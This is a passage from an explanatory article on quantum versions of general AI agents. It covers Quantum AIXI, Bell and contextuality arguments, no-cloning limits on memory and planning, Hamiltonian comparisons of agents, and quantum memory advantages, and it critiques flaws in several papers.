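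The paper also says that proving this is an open question, and its proof sketch has a gap. The paper argues that the distance never rises on average and that the total reduction can't exceed the starting distance. But a distance that falls from 10 to 9 in the first round and then stays there satisfies both conditions, whereas the theorem would require it to be at most 0.01 after 1,000 rounds. The classical proof works because it limits the *sum* of the prediction errors over all rounds, so their average has to shrink.

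Perrier lists further obstacles:

- Nobody has settled which quantum environments to include. Perrier assumes that switching from one universal quantum computer to another changes complexities by at most a constant, and proving this is harder than in the classical case.
- Each measurement alters the environment, so the probability of later results depends on the whole sequence of earlier measurements.
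- Quantum complexity is uncomputable, like the classical kind, and can also be enormous. A string of 50 bits never needs a program much longer than 50 bits, but describing an arbitrary state of 50 qubits may take a number of bits comparable to its quadrillion amplitudes.
- The weights take no account of the time or equipment needed to prepare a state or simulate an environment.
- Even with error correction, real hardware would leave some noise, which would weaken the conditions of the theorem.

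The quantum version also keeps AIXI's dependence on the reference machine. An agent whose reference machine is a badly chosen universal quantum computer could still refuse to explore because it expects "hell".

### Four combinations of algorithm and hardware

Perrier and Bennett classify possible AGIs by whether the algorithm and the hardware are classical or quantum. The examples here come from systems already described.

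| | Classical hardware | Quantum hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Classical algorithm** | GPT-6 Astra | A phone game on a quantum computer |
| **Quantum algorithm** | A simulation of the agent that listens for the tiger | An agent that stores and processes its beliefs in qubits |

Perrier and Bennett are mainly interested in the last combination, for which no general system exists. The classification has no separate category for hybrids, such as an ordinary AI that sends chemistry problems to a quantum computer, though these are the most practical proposals. They leave hybrids to future research.

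The restrictions derived from quantum theory depend on an agent's hardware as well as its algorithm. An ordinary computer that simulates a quantum agent stores the amplitudes as numbers, so it can read and copy them without disturbing the agent's state, although the simulation may need an impossible amount of memory.

### Bell's theorem and separated parts

*Bell's theorem* shows that measurement results from distant entangled particles can be correlated in ways that no instructions carried by the particles could produce, unless one particle can influence the other faster than light.

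Perrier applies this to an agent with two separated parts, Alice and Bob, who play a game. Each receives a random bit and answers yes or no without communicating. They win if their answers match, unless both bits are 1, when their answers must differ. If both always say yes, they win 75% of the time, and no classical strategy does better.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have one of a pair of entangled qubits. They choose measurement angles according to their bits, so that the angles are 22.5° apart when the answers should match and 67.5° apart when they should differ. The probability that the results match is the squared cosine of the angle between the measurements, so they win about 85% of the time.

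This is a proved advantage for an agent with quantum parts, but it holds only if Alice and Bob are not allowed to communicate. If Alice could tell Bob her bit, they would win every time without any qubits. The entangled qubits can't carry the message because, as Perrier and Bennett note, entanglement does not allow signalling faster than light.

Perrier also claims, it seems mistakenly, that AIXI could never predict or achieve the 85%, because its models of the world are local. By Perrier's own formula, AIXI considers all computable environments, including a program that receives both angles, calculates the squared cosine and produces results with the right probabilities. Bell's theorem rules out only a program split into two halves that can't communicate. AIXI could therefore learn to expect the 85%, and it could also choose the angles, since that takes only ordinary instructions to the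 measuring devices.

### Contextuality

*Contextuality* means that a quantum system can't have fixed results for all possible measurements regardless of which other measurements are made with them. Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker proved this in 1967. A later example that requires only multiplication, the Peres–Mermin square, is a three-by-three grid of measurements on two qubits. Each measurement gives +1 or −1, and the three in any row or column can be made together. Quantum theory predicts that the three results multiply to +1 in every row and in the first two columns, but to −1 in the third column.

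Suppose all nine results existed beforehand. Multiplying them row by row would give +1, and multiplying the same nine numbers column by column would give −1. This is impossible, so no such set of results exists.

Perrier and Bennett conclude from this that an agent can't describe a quantum part of itself as a list of facts whose truth doesn't depend on how it checks them. They are right, but the agent can still list probabilities, because quantum theory gives each result the same probability whichever compatible measurements accompany it. Perrier goes further and says that a history like AIXI's isn't enough for prediction, because the agent would also need the whole schedule of future measurements. But AIXI predicts the results of each action separately, and its history already records which measurements it chose. It doesn't assume that the results existed before the measurements.

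### A memory that the agent cannot copy

The *no-cloning theorem* has more practical consequences. Under this theorem, no operation can perfectly copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Suppose an agent stores a belief in one qubit, with amplitudes of 0.6 for 0 and −0.8 for 1, and keeps no other record of these numbers.

If the agent measures the qubit to inspect its belief, it gets a single 0 or 1 and can't recover the amplitudes.

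It might try to make a backup first, using a machine that turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. A quantum operation acts on each part of a superposition separately, so the machine produces something quite different from two copies:

| Results | Amplitude from the machine | Amplitude for two true copies |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 01 | 0 | −0.48 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.48 |
| 11 | −0.8 | 0.64 |

Measurements of the machine's two qubits always agree, whereas measurements of two true copies would agree only 54% of the time. The attempt to copy also damages the original qubit. If the operation from the value function example is applied to it afterwards, the probability of measuring 1 is 50%, instead of the 98% it would have been before the attempt.

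Planning has the same problem. A classical agent can copy its memory, imagine a different action with each copy, and compare the outcomes. The quantum agent would use up its only copy on the first action. Imperfect copies are possible but poor. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) gives the best possible *fidelity*, the probability that a copy passes a test for the original state. It is 83% for two copies and 70% for ten, and falls towards 67% as the number grows. A random state would pass 50% of the time on average.

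These restrictions apply only to an unknown state. If the agent keeps an ordinary record of how it prepared the qubit, it can prepare any number of others in the same state. It can also copy a state that it knows to be either 0 or 1. If a calculation on the qubit gives an answer with certainty, the agent can copy the answer and then reverse the calculation, which restores the qubit. A designer would therefore have good reason to keep the agent's goals, plans and programs in ordinary memory and use qubits only where they help.

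Perrier and Bennett conclude that a classical agent can confirm its identity by examining itself repeatedly, while a quantum agent changes irreversibly when it measures itself. In the later *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (2026), Perrier uses the mathematics of operations whose order matters to argue that strong self-modification may undermine the lasting identity that a superintelligence is supposed to have. This argument concerns self-modification in general and does not depend on quantum hardware.

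### Whether a purely quantum agent could choose

Adlam and colleagues argue that the no-cloning theorem rules out purely quantum agents, meaning those with no measurements and no known set of states to rely on. They require an agent to model the world, use the model to compare actions, and reliably take the best one. They argue that the first two require copying, and that a purely quantum system can't do the third even if the environment supplies unlimited copies of the state.

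In one example, the agent's goal is to turn a qubit into 0. The qubit has a 75% chance of giving 0, so leaving it alone is better than swapping 0 and 1, which would reduce the chance to 25%. The agent tries each action on a separate copy and lets the two copies control what happens to a third. Because the copies are superpositions, they control the third qubit in a mixture of ways, and its chance of giving 0 is only 62.5%, lower than if the agent had left it alone without deliberating.

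However, the example gives each action only one trial. With 100 copies per action, a quantum circuit could count how often each action succeeds and use the larger count to control the final step. The worse action would have the larger count with a probability of less than one in a trillion. No circuit makes the right choice with certainty for every possible state, but the definition requires only reliability. The argument from copying is stronger, because real environments rarely supply 100 identical copies of an unknown state.

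Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't rule out Quantum AIXI, which makes measurements and can store the results in ordinary memory. Adlam and colleagues accept that agency is possible once the agent knows which set of distinguishable states its environment uses. Their result is best read as an argument for hybrid agents.

### Comparing agents by their Hamiltonians

*Hamiltonian Formalism for Comparing Quantum and Classical Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) uses Hamiltonians to compare classical and quantum agents in the same terms. In physics, a *Hamiltonian* is a formula, usually for a system's energy, that determines how the system changes over time. Perrier builds an agent's Hamiltonian by adding terms for induction, reasoning, recursion, learning and sensing, each with a classical and a quantum form. The reasoning term, for example, is supposed to add energy whenever the agent's state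 breaks a logical rule, so that the lowest-energy states are logically consistent.

The comparison depends on whether the terms *commute*, which roughly means their order makes no difference. A toy example uses two qubits for the quantum agent's policy, one for its sensor and one for the environment. The sensing and reasoning terms don't commute, so taking a reading can change whether the agent satisfies its logical rule. Perrier says the terms of the corresponding classical agent all commute.

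Perrier's paper is wrong to treat the classical agent's operations as commuting. The agent's learning has one term for its error and another for the speed at which its settings change. If these two commuted, the error would stay constant and the agent would never learn. The paper's formula for classical reasoning also mistakenly adds the penalty when the agent satisfies a rule. Both mistakes look repairable, and it is still useful to ask which of an agent's activities disturb one another. But the order of operations matters for classical agents too, so it can't be the whole difference between them and quantum agents. The paper doesn't calculate how well either agent would perform, and Perrier leaves experiments on small quantum computers to future work.

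### Whether a quantum agent would be more general

A quantum agent can't beat AIXI on Legg and Hutter's measure, because AIXI is by definition the measure's upper bound, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes. The measure includes quantum environments that take ordinary instructions and return ordinary results, since a classical program can simulate them and AIXI's definition puts no limit on how long that takes.

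Quantum hardware could therefore help only when an agent has limited resources or when the measure leaves out the task. In Perrier's example of the first case, an environment sends particles of light through a network of mirrors. Most experts believe that no classical computer can efficiently calculate the probabilities of the results for large networks, so a classical agent with limited time might choose badly if its reward depended on them. Perrier expects a classical agent to do about as well as a quantum one where there is little entanglement, but considers it an open question when Quantum AIXI would have an advantage.

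The best results concern memory. *Quantum adaptive agents with efficient long-term memories* (Elliott, Gu and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that has to tick at random intervals and start again whenever it receives a signal. It must remember how long ago it last ticked. A classical agent needs about one more bit each time the timing becomes twice as precise. Similar times require similar behaviour, so a quantum agent can store them as overlapping states, and its memory requirement levels off. The difference in memory therefore grows without limit as the timing becomes more precise.

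Elliott and colleagues measure memory by the average information stored, a measure that suits many agents sharing a memory better than it suits a single agent. *Single-shot online sequence classification with unbounded quantum memory advantage* (2026) instead measures the size of the physical system that one agent needs. Quantum agents may also save energy, and *Energetic advantages for quantum agents in online execution of complex strategies* (2025) derives conditions that guarantee this. In *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex*, Kechrimparis, Barnett and colleagues (2025) show that one strategy can need more memory than another for a classical agent but less for a quantum agent.

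In these comparisons, both agents carry out the same strategy, so the quantum agent is more efficient but not more general. With the same amount of memory, a quantum agent might carry out strategies that a classical agent couldn't, and this is the most promising route to greater generality. But error correction could cancel the gain. If each reliable qubit needs 1,000 physical ones, a classical agent could replace it with 1,000 ordinary bits, which are enough to divide the clock's time into 2^1000 steps.

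Some tasks require quantum memory. Suppose an agent receives a qubit in an unknown state and must return it an hour later. An agent with a good quantum memory can return it intact, but one with only classical memory has to measure the qubit and prepare a replacement, which passes a test for the original state at most two-thirds of the time on average. This makes the agent with quantum memory more general only if such tasks count toward generality. None of these papers compares quantum and classical agents across a broad range of tasks.

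Experiments are still at a much earlier stage. *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers* (2026) concerns thought experiments in which one observer treats another as a quantum system. In the paper, an observer must acquire information about another system and use it to choose later actions. This requirement is stricter than the one in earlier experiments with light, but a device as simple as a thermostat meets it.
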